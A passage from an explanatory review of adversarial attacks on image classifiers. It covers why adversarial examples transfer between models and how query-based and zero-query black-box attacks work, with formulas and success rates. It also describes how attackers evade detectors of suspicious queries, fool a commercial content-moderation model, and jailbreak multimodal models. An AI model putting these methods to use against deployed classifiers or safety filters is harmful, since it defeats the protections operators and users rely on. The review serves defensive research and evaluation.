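Tramèr and colleagues also examined how many different directions an attacker can use to alter a given image. The gradient is the best direction, but others work too if they point partly the same way. There can be up to 1/α² directions, all at right angles to one another, that each raise the error by a fraction α of what the gradient would achieve. If a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to fool the model, an attacker has up to 25 such directions to choose from.

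In an experiment with two fully connected digit-recognition networks, an average of 44.28 directions of change to an input fooled the network used to find them, and 24.87 of these also fooled the other. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Adversarial examples therefore fill large regions, and those of two models can overlap substantially.

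The researchers then found that, for most pairs of models, the distance from a test image to a model's decision boundary was larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attacker who changes an image slightly more than necessary to fool the first model will therefore usually fool the second too. This also explains why larger changes transfer better.

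The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, where only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions found on the source model transferred. The measurements cover digits and Android malware, and the changes to the digits were large, with a Euclidean length of 5. The account also describes transfer more than it explains it, since it leaves open why the boundaries lie close together.

### Fragile patterns in the data

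*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the reason to the training data. It argues that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the right label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use these patterns as readily as it uses an animal's ears or tail. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns fools both.

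The researchers defined this exactly for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. For example, if y·f(x) averages 0.6 and the attacker can lower it by 1.0 on every image, the new average is −0.4, so the feature helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack.

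To test whether models learn from such features, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took an image, chose a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that class, and used that class as its label. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these pairs and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. It reached good accuracy, although nothing a person could see in the training images matched their labels, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes.

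In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a model that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably harder to fool. Both results held when the new classifier had a different design from the model used to make the dataset, as one would expect if the weakness comes from the data.

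These experiments are strong evidence that fragile, predictive patterns exist and that ordinary models use them, but they do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such patterns and from which a model cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features", arguing that a truly useful pattern should also support other kinds of learning, not just classification with labels. An attacker also cannot use the theory to work out how many fragile patterns two particular models share.

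### Aligned gradients and simple substitutes

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, set aside the origin of the agreement and asked what determines its effect. If the target's error changes roughly linearly over the attacker's small step, and the budget limits the step's Euclidean length to ε, the best step for the substitute raises the target's error by about

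ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length measures how sensitive the target is to any small change, and the cosine measures how well the substitute guesses the harmful direction. In the linear example, cos φ is exactly 2a − 1, so agreement on 75% of signs corresponds to a cosine of 0.5.

Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, which is how much the substitute's error surface varies with its training set. A complex model's surface can have many small peaks whose positions depend on the training set. An attacker who climbs one of these peaks has found a weakness of that substitute only. A simpler model's surface changes less from one training set to another, so an image that fools it is more likely to fool other models.

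The researchers compared logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, neural networks and other classifiers on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. The results supported all three factors. Targets with larger gradients were easier to fool, better-aligned substitutes produced more damaging attacks, and simpler models usually made better substitutes. The last finding agrees with the success of logistic regression in the 2016 matrix. In these experiments, the attacker could not query the target and had only a separate set of similar data.

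The formula is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. A defender can reduce the size of the target's gradients, but an attacker without the target's parameters cannot calculate the angle φ. The formula is also an approximation for small steps, and many attacks in this literature use large ones. It does not explain why the alignment exists, so the explanation must come from something else, such as shared features in the data.

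### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have tried to separate what models share from what is specific to each. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) considered two networks that represent inputs differently inside but give the same output for every input, so an altered input must affect both equally. Now suppose an attacker could make the same change directly to both networks' internal representations. If the second representation is a random rotation of the first, the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network, relative to the first, is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that is 3.5%.

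The researchers then trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting point. Changes to the input images fooled the other networks about as often as the network they were crafted on, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal layers fooled the attacked network but rarely worked on the others, except sometimes at the first layer. Fooling the other networks through input changes was easy in this test, because the designs were identical and ε was at least 0.25, a huge change for a photograph. The contrast with the internal layers is more informative, because it suggests that models trained on similar data learn a similar mapping from inputs to outputs even when their internal workings differ. An attacker who changes inputs can therefore succeed without knowing those workings.

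Another line of work looks for the cause in how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. A change to one feature then disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link to adversarial examples in toy models and in the image network ResNet18. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traced transfer back to the data. Correlations between inputs constrain how the features overlap, and the overlaps determine which changes fool the network. Two models that arrange their features alike should therefore share weaknesses. The paper's evidence shows that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, so it complements the older explanations rather than replacing them.

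*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that models that had undergone adversarial training, which makes them harder to fool, were better substitutes for attacking other models. The study measured which parts of an image each model relied on, and found that adversarially trained models relied more on the meaningful parts of the object, while ordinary models relied on small, scattered details peculiar to each. Attacks on the meaningful parts carried over to more models. Attacks made using ordinary models still transferred well between similar models, such as a small and a large version of the same design.

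*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derived a limited theoretical guarantee, a two-part bound on the attacker's result against the target. The first part is how well the attack works on the substitutes, and the second is a gap that depends on how much the target differs from them. The attacker can measure the first part but not the second, because the target is unknown. The paper also recommends "flat" adversarial examples, which keep working when slightly disturbed, but *RobustBlack* describes the evidence that flatness helps as conflicting.

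### When transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample to the most pessimistic hypothesis about transfer, which is that examples crafted on one model will fool another if both are accurate at the task and easy to fool directly. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and examples transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then added a mark to two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

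The product of the two pixels now gives the answer every time. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it learned to rely on the mark, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models were still easy to fool. The ordinary gradient attack worked on the linear model, and flipping the signs of the two pixels worked on the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred to the other model, so fooling both required combining the two changes. The researchers did not know whether any natural dataset behaves like this. But the example proves that attacks do not automatically transfer between models that are easy to fool, and that transfer depends on what the models have learned.

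Adversarial training of the target can also prevent most transfer, if the changes used in training are large enough. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier at ε = 0.3 with images that fooled their substitute over 93% of the time. The images fooled 38.54% of the time a target trained on changes of 0.15, but only 1.31% of the time one trained on changes of 0.3.Рaising the attack to ε = 0.4 increased the second rate only to 10.30%. But Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the target's boundary too little to prevent transfer, although the average gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The protection therefore seems to depend on how the defender trains the model and which attack is used.

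Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer, transfer between models less readily than untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports a large study by Liu and colleagues, who found that transferable untargeted examples are easy to find, while targeted ones rarely keep their intended label on the new model. The new model may still misclassify a targeted example but give it a different wrong label. Two-class systems such as malware detectors lack this protection because each input has only one possible wrong label.

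Models that classify ordinary images the same way may still rely on different parts of them. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) gives the example of a snake photograph that ResNet-18 and Swin, a different type of network, classify identically. ResNet-18 relied on the belly, and Swin relied on the head and tail. A change concentrated on the belly may not change Swin's answer.

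The results of a single attack can therefore vary enormously between models. Gupta and colleagues crafted pieces of text to make models that accept both images and text comply with harmful requests. They crafted each piece on two models and tried it on 14 others, where the success rate of a single piece ranged from 0% to 100%. The text tended to work better on models built around the same language model as the originals. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between systems that detect faked images also depended on the pair of models. For one attack, it mattered most whether the two detectors had the same underlying network, while for another, their pretraining and training data mattered more.

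An attacker also cannot tell from an average transfer rate which inputs will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific example would transfer to an unseen model. This uncertainty matters far more to an attacker who has one attempt than to one who can freely try thousands of inputs.

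Defenders face the same uncertainty. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider it infeasible to map every region where a model's errors might overlap with those of some substitute. They propose testing each model against at least one substitute that resembles it internally and one that does not, but they report no experiments showing how well this predicts the risk. The deepfake study gives a reason to use more than one substitute, because a low transfer rate may mean only that the tester picked a poor match, and an attacker may pick a better one.

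## What can an attacker learn by querying the target, and can the defender stop it?

An attacker who can send inputs to the target and see its outputs can work out which changes to an input would fool it, without using a substitute model. This takes anywhere from a few hundred queries to over a million. The defender can make the outputs less informative, limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns in the queries.

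### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many hosted classifiers return a probability for each class. An attacker can use these scores to measure how close the target is to a mistake:

g(x) = ln p_wrong(x) − ln p_correct(x)

Here p_correct is the probability of the right label, and p_wrong is the probability of the most likely wrong one. The target misclassifies the image once g rises above zero. To find out how one pixel affects g, the attacker makes it slightly brighter and queries the target, then makes it slightly darker and queries again:

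slope at pixel i ≈ [g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

where δ is the size of the change and eᵢ indicates that only pixel i changes. Suppose the target gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.90 for "3" and 0.06 for "8", so g = −2.708. With δ = 0.01, g might be −2.704 for the brighter pixel and −2.712 for the darker one. The slope is then 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.4, so the attacker should brighten this pixel. After measuring every pixel, the attacker can apply the fast gradient sign method without knowing the parameters.

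At two queries per component, measuring the slopes takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 301,056 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. An attack that takes several steps repeats the measurement at each one. In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of queries by changing random groups of eight components together. The target's responses then give the average slope of each group, and the attacker moves all eight components in the same direction. Some components move the wrong way, but a digit needs only 196 queries per step.

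The researchers tested untargeted attacks with ε = 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Attack | Queries per digit | Success on digits | Queries per photograph | Success on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, each component separately | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| Many steps, each component separately | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
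| Many steps, groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Grouping makes a one-step attack much less accurate but does little harm to one with many steps, because the attacker draws new groups each time and the errors tend to cancel. Bhagoji and colleagues also used the method on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data they had never seen. With about 200 queries per image, they fooled its detector of sexual content on 95.2% of a sample of only 21 images. They also altered a photograph of a drug and a syringe so that Clarifai's content-moderation model, which had labelled the original "drug" with full confidence, labelled it "safe".

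Another way to save queries is to change all the components at once in random directions. Each direction u is a list of random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the attacker averages over n of them:

gradient of g ≈ (1/nσ) Σ g(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the changes. If brightening a pixel raises g, directions that brighten it will tend to score higher than those that darken it. The effects of the other pixels cancel on average because their random numbers are unrelated. The attacker chooses n, so the cost no longer depends directly on the size of the image, though too few directions give a poor estimate. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, put the typical cost of such an attack at about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, even when the attacker wants one chosen wrong label.

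Querying can also defeat some models that resist transferred examples. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that they had adversarially trained on single-step examples. The one-step attack succeeded 2.8% of the time, but the many-step attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Training on many-step examples held every attack to a success rate of 11.6% or less. On CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded about 55% of the time after the same kind of training. The trained classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 79.1%, compared with 92.4% for the undefended model.

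### Following the boundary with labels only

Label-only attacks can learn something only in the narrow region near the decision boundary, which *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives as their main difficulty. Attackers therefore begin on the wrong side of the boundary and work back towards the original image. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack from 2020, does this in four steps:

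1. The attacker picks an image that the target already misclassifies, such as a picture of something else.
2. The attacker moves it towards the original by repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. At the boundary, the attacker tries many small random changes and records which ones the target misclassifies. Averaging these directions and subtracting the others gives an estimate of the gradient.
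4. The attacker moves a little further into the wrong region along this gradient, then returns to step 2.

The earlier Boundary Attack takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the target still misclassifies it. It does not estimate a gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues report that it needed up to 1.2 million queries. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report a lower figure of 30,000 to 35,000 queries for the Boundary Attack on an undefended model, and 20,000 to 24,000 for HopSkipJump.

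Success rates for these attacks mean little unless the size of the change is also reported. The attacker starts with a misclassified image and uses most of the queries to reduce its difference from the original. An attack that stops early therefore still counts as a success, even though its image may look nothing like the original.

### Combining queries with a substitute

An attacker can use a substitute model to find promising directions, then check and correct them by querying the target. The 2025 paper on ray search proposes two label-only attacks, one that works without a substitute and one that uses substitutes to improve its gradient estimates. It reports that the two outperformed 13 earlier methods on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 datasets and against a model that links images with text.

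In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) claim to prove that a combined attack will find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. Their attacker asks the target to label 300 images, the original and the 299 most similar to it in a larger collection, and trains a small substitute model on the answers. In each round, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on the substitute and tries it on the target. If the example fails, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's label, retrains the substitute and searches a smaller region around that example.

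The attack must succeed by round k if

ε · γ · tᵏ ≤ m.

Here ε is the starting budget, t is a number below 1 that sets how fast the search region shrinks, and γ is the fastest rate at which the substitute's scores can change with its input. The substitute must agree with the target on every training image with a confidence of at least m, measured as half the gap between its top two scores. Chistyakova and Pautov used ε = 0.125 and t = 0.99. With those values, a γ of 100 and an m of 0.1 would give a limit of 481 rounds.

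If an example fails to fool the target, the target still labels it correctly, so the retrained substitute must label it correctly too, with confidence m. Within a small enough region around that example, the substitute's scores can't change enough to produce a different label. But the theorem assumes that the attacker finds an adversarial example for the substitute in every round, which is compatible with this limit only if the attack on the target has already succeeded.

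The guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. If the target has no adversarial example within the budget, the attacker will eventually fail to find one for the substitute, and the guarantee will no longer apply. The theorem therefore does not prove that every black-box model can be fooled. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that the assumptions can be checked in practice, and they list making the theorem less dependent on this one as future work.

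In their experiments, the attack fooled the target on all 100 images in every test. When the target returned only labels, the attack used about 488 queries per ImageNet photograph, but the largest change to any component averaged 0.153 on one model and 0.165 on another. Both averages are about five times the common budget of 8/255 and exceed the stated starting budget of 0.125, so some of the attacks apparently went outside the region the theorem covers.

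Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, combined the two approaches to make adversarial patches, which change only one part of an image but can change it by any amount. They used a substitute to choose where to put the patch and to run the first 400 steps of its design. They then refined it over 200 more steps by changing it in random directions and querying the target, with at most 12,000 queries. The patch covered 14% of the image. The untargeted attack was tested on five models, with 500 ImageNet photographs each, and its success rate ranged from 89% to 97%.

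The paper's main aim was to make patches that people would not notice. In a test of patches from the white-box version of the attack, 28 participants identified the altered image only 4.2% of the time. On an automatic measure of visible difference, where lower is better, the black-box patches scored 0.22 to 0.27, while the white-box patches on ImageNet scored 0.06 to 0.23.

The table compares attacks on undefended models. The changes are fractions of the full brightness range. Where a cell gives two figures, each is for a different target model.

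| Attack and source | What the attacker uses | Images | Queries per image | Success | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimated in groups, Bhagoji and colleagues | Scores | CIFAR-10 | 7,680 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Square Attack, Chistyakova and Pautov | Scores | ImageNet | 500 | 98%, 26% | 0.25 |
| HopSkipJump, Chistyakova and Pautov | Labels | ImageNet | 500 | 100%, 100% | 0.36, 0.56 on average |
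| Contract And Conquer, Chistyakova and Pautov | Labels and a substitute | ImageNet | 488, 489 | 100%, 100% | 0.15, 0.17 on average |
| Patch attack, Dutta and Zhang | Scores and a substitute | ImageNet | Up to 12,000 | 89–97% | Any size, on 14% of the image |

The Square Attack changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, without estimating a gradient. HopSkipJump reached its 100% success rate with changes large enough to ruin most photographs.

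These query counts are all per image, whereas an attacker who trains a substitute queries the target only to train it and can then craft any number of images on the substitute. Shi and colleagues allowed 150,000 queries for their substitute attack on CIFAR-10. An attacker who estimates gradients at 7,680 queries per image exceeds that total after 20 images. Querying the target directly for each image therefore takes fewer queries when the attacker needs to fool it on only a few inputs.

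### Withholding or blurring the scores

The simplest defence is to return only labels, without scores. Bhagoji and colleagues estimated that earlier label-only attacks needed about ten times as many queries as attacks that used scores, for images of similar size. But the defence gives much less protection against combined attacks. Chistyakova and Pautov's attack still succeeded every time without scores, using about the same number of queries, although the average change to the image was 9% to 40% larger, depending on the model and dataset.

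Rounding the scores is a milder measure. In the earlier example, changing one pixel moved the probability of "8" from about 0.0598 to 0.0602. Both round to 0.06, so the attacker sees no change. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, the success rate of their attacks fell to at most 28%, even for the many-step versions. They did not adapt the attacks, such as by making larger test changes that would survive the rounding. A label-only attack ignores the scores, so rounding them can't protect a model better than withholding them.

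Adding noise to the scores also makes the gradient harder to estimate. If the noise is fresh for every query, the attacker can average it out, but reducing the noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. Feng and colleagues consider a stronger version, which answers suspicious queries with random labels or noisy scores. They expect that an attacker could detect this from the distribution of the answers, though they did not test it. They also note that a random label may be wrong for an unaltered image, which gives the attacker an error without any change to the image. Legitimate users would get the same unreliable answers, and they also lose information when the defender rounds or withholds scores.

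### Limiting the number of queries

A rate limit slows the attacker down but leaves each answer just as useful. At 100 queries a day, an attack like Contract And Conquer would take five days per image, the patch attack up to 120 days, and a full gradient estimate for one colour photograph more than eight years. Five days is hardly an obstacle, so stopping the most efficient attacks would take a stricter limit, which would probably also shut out many ordinary customers.

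The rate limit's effectiveness also depends on how well the defender can tell users apart. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish the 120-day attack in six days. Feng and colleagues consider the cost of extra accounts minimal, which is reasonable for a public service but not for one that checks every user's identity. None of the studies discussed here tested a rate limit against an attacker trying to evade it.

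Charging for queries does little to deter attackers. Feng and colleagues found that large hosted services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so 12,000 queries would cost $12 to $18.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Attacks that probe one image send the target many near-copies of it, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a record of past queries and checking it for runs of similar images. Its detector used a neural network trained to judge how similar two images are. The paper reported that the detector easily caught the best attacks of the time and still worked when attackers disguised their queries.

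This detector kept a separate record for each account and banned an account when its queries became too similar. Feng and colleagues switched to a new account after each ban. Six standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, using 2 to 21 accounts on average.

Later detectors, such as Blacklight, compare each query with those from all accounts, so spreading queries across accounts no longer helps the attacker. Blacklight reduces each image to a set of short codes computed from its parts, and rejects a query if too many of its codes match those of an earlier one. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it stopped every standard attack.

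But each rejection also reveals something about the detector's similarity threshold. Feng and colleagues used this to adapt the attacks. The attacker first finds out how different two queries must be for the detector to accept them, then makes later queries that far apart and replaces any that are still rejected. They tested Blacklight and a similar detector on three sets of images, and a third detector on malware. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

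The detectors did make the attacks more expensive. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the adapted version of the random-direction attack needed about 1,540 queries instead of 900. The largest extra cost, about $18 per image, was for label-only attacks on ImageNet that sought one chosen label. Those attacks were also less reliable, and two of them succeeded only half the time against Blacklight. An untargeted label-only attack succeeded 93% of the time with about 1,000 queries.

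Stricter settings did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold so that it also rejected queries that were less alike, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of harmless images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. One attack succeeded 95% of the time even against two detectors running together. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes these failures to comparing queries one pair at a time, which causes false alarms when harmless queries look alike and lets an attacker adjust each query to stay just below the threshold.

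Lee and colleagues' 2026 detector instead tracks how the target's scores change over a series of similar queries. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the scores drift, whereas the scores for harmless similar queries, such as consecutive frames from a fixed camera, should vary without a pattern. The detector groups similar queries, using a comparison with secret random elements that make it harder to probe, and then tests their scores statistically for drift. It can run this test even if users see only labels, because the defender always has the scores.

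On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless sequences, mainly camera frames and noisy copies of a single image. The detector is therefore a clear improvement over Blacklight for any system that monitors a fixed scene.

The evidence that it resists adapted attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two attacks, adapted using Feng and colleagues' method, on 20 images from each dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks may also have been weaker than Feng and colleagues', because they failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues' had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time.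 Lee and colleagues did not test the adapted attacks that had worked best against Blacklight on ImageNet.

All these detectors depend on the attacker sending many versions of the same image. An attacker who trains a substitute model on thousands of different images, sending each one once, gives them much less to compare. An attacker who does all the work on other models may send the target only the finished image.

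## How well do attacks work when the attacker cannot query the target?

In a zero-query attack, the attacker uses their own models to craft inputs and sends only the finished inputs to the target. Rate limits and query detectors therefore offer little protection, but the attacker can't correct an input that fails.

The attack on MetaMind's classifier used thousands of the target's labels to train the substitute, so it does not meet this definition. In a zero-query attack, the substitutes are usually public models that someone else has trained. The attacker still has to know what task the target performs. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a toolkit for comparing black-box attacks, an attack can transfer only if the substitute and the target perform the same task. Even then, as Chistyakova and Pautov stress, transfer is never guaranteed.

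### How attackers raise the transfer rate

An attack that follows one substitute's gradient too closely exploits errors that only that substitute makes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on photographs in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. One step of the fast gradient sign method fooled the substitute 49.2% of the time and three similar networks 45% of the time on average. Ten smaller steps fooled the substitute 99.6% of the time but the other three only 29% of the time.

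Attackers have several ways to avoid this. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists momentum, varied inputs, groups of models and a preference for "flat" solutions. Momentum smooths the search by keeping a running total of past gradients:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

The last term is the current gradient divided by the sum of the absolute values of its components, so every step counts equally. The factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. The attacker moves each pixel according to the total's sign instead of the latest gradient's.

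Suppose μ = 1 and one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are +3, −1, +2 and −1, in some small unit. Without momentum, the pixel's value goes up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the value goes up every time. Brief reversals, which are more likely to be quirks of the substitute, no longer change the pixel's direction. In Wang and colleagues' tests, momentum raised the ten-step attack's average success against the three similar networks from 29% to 50%.

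Some attacks also average the gradient over several points near the current image to find a region where all the images fool the substitute. An image in the middle of a wide region is more likely to fool the target too, even if the target's boundary lies in a slightly different place. MEF, the most successful attack of this type in Wang and colleagues' tests, searches for such regions, although the evidence from other tests is mixed.

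The attacker can also make copies of the image that are resized, shifted, rotated in blocks or mixed with other pictures, and average the gradients over them. A change that works only when every pixel is exactly in place contributes little to this average. Random resizing and padding raised the momentum attack's average success over 13 models from 38.3% to 49.6%. L2T, which learns what combination of transformations to use at each step, reached 76.4%.

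Crafting on several models at once helps for a reason that the earlier linear example makes clear. There, the substitute's weights matched the target's signs on 75% of the inputs, and the attack lowered the target's score by 0.392. Suppose the attacker has three such substitutes, whose mismatches are independent, and moves each input in the direction that most of them favour. The majority is right with probability

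0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844,

so the score falls by 0.784 × (2 × 0.844 − 1) = 0.539. An image that scored +0.5 on the target kept its class when the attacker had one substitute, and now changes class. If the three substitutes had identical signs, the majority would be right only 75% of the time, and the attacker would gain nothing from the extra two.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The momentum attack fooled them 23% of the time on average when it was crafted on one convolutional network, and 54% of the time when it was crafted on four different ones. An attack that used many slightly altered versions of a single network fooled them only 25% of the time.

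Finally, the attacker can retrain the substitute so that attacks crafted on it work better against the target. One method, DRA, adjusts a network so that its gradients follow how images of each class are distributed rather than the network's own peculiarities. Attacks crafted on the adjusted network fooled the transformers 82% of the time.

### Transfer rates on ImageNet photographs

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared many of them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set and set ε = 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range and twice the budget that Shi and colleagues used. Unless otherwise stated, the only substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers, an adversarially trained model and four models with other defences.

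The table gives average success rates for the two ordinary groups, calculated from the individual results, and the rate for the adversarially trained model.

| Attack | Label sought | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small gradient steps | Any wrong one | 29% | 12% | 40% |
| The same with momentum | Any wrong one | 50% | 23% | 41% |
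| Momentum, four convolutional substitutes | Any wrong one | Used as substitutes | 54% | 43% |
| MEF | Any wrong one | 94% | 82% | 48% |
| L2T | Any wrong one | 93% | 80% | 49% |
| OPS | Any wrong one | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| L2T | One chosen label | 83% | 74% | 0.2% |
| OPS | One chosen label | 24% | 23% | 45% |

OPS combines many image transformations with random changes to the image. Its untargeted results suggest that an attacker with one public network can now fool most ordinary ImageNet classifiers without querying them, even when their design is quite different from that network's. The simpler attacks in the first two rows were about half as successful against transformers as against convolutional networks, while OPS is almost equally successful against both.

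Targeted attacks are still less reliable than untargeted ones, but their successes are no longer rare. L2T produced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of images, depending on which ordinary model was the target. It averaged 56.6% over all 13 models, although its inventors designed it for untargeted attacks. Everywhere, which Wang and colleagues name as the best image-transforming method for targeted attacks, averaged 41.3%. Some simpler methods hardly worked. The plain attack on several models at once, which was very effective when any wrong label would do, produced the chosen label less than 1% of the time on every transformer.

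Adversarial training gave much better protection. Apart from OPS, no targeted attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time against the adversarially trained model. OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time, far more often than the other attacks and far more often than it did against undefended models, so this result needs independent confirmation.

The untargeted figures for this model overstate the attacks' effect because they include images the model would misclassify anyway, and adversarially trained ImageNet models make many such mistakes. Even the weakest attacks scored about 40% against this model, so its ordinary mistakes probably account for most of MEF's 48%.

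The effectiveness of other defences depended heavily on which attack was used. DiffPure, for example, uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. The older ten-step attack without momentum succeeded against it 8.7% of the time, compared with 44.3% for MEF and 88.9% for OPS. An owner who had tested DiffPure only against the older attack would have greatly overestimated its protection.

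### Adversarially trained models as substitutes

The adversarially trained model in these tests faced attacks crafted on an ordinary network. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) found that adversarially trained models make better substitutes, and also measured how much they help against targets trained the same way. Its researchers assembled 36 network designs, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained model. For the transfer test, they used small versions of four designs as substitutes and larger versions of eight as targets. Each was included with both kinds of training, for a total of 8 substitutes and 16 targets.

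The attack altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, with ε = 16/255. It combined momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of images running from black to the full picture. The table gives the targets' accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The figures for unaltered images are averages of the individual results.

| Target's training | Unaltered images | Crafted on ordinary substitutes | Crafted on adversarially trained substitutes |
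|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained substitutes were only modestly more effective than ordinary ones against ordinary targets, but much more effective against adversarially trained targets. Images crafted on ordinary substitutes reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by about a quarter, while images crafted on adversarially trained substitutes reduced it by about four-fifths. A defender who tested only with ordinary substitutes would wrongly conclude that adversarial training had stopped most of the attack.

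The researchers see a risk to the whole population of models, since each published robust model gives attackers a better substitute. The effect is well supported, because it appeared with both convolutional networks and transformers. But the attack used a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 that the defenders had trained for. Direct attacks at only 5/255 reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained versions of these designs to 13% or less, so nobody should expect them to withstand 16/255. Papernot and colleagues had found far better protection on digits when the training changes were as large as the attack's. The experiment therefore does not show how well robust substitutes would work against a target trained for the full budget.

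The results for individual pairs also show when an attacker should prefer an ordinary substitute. All the targets in the next table had ordinary training.

| Substitute and target | Accuracy on unaltered images | Crafted on the ordinary version | Crafted on the adversarially trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, DenseNet201 | 74.8% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, EfficientNet-B7 | 76.2% | 14.4% | 22.9% |
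| ViT-Tiny, ViT-Base | 83.8% | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| DenseNet121, ViT-Base | 83.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, DenseNet201 | 74.8% | 34.3% | 24.5% |

In the first three pairs, where the substitute is a smaller version of the target's design, the ordinary substitute worked better. The adversarially trained substitute worked better in the last two, where one model is convolutional and the other is a transformer. An attacker who knows the target's family can exploit weaknesses specific to that family, but one who does not know it does better with an adversarially trained substitute.

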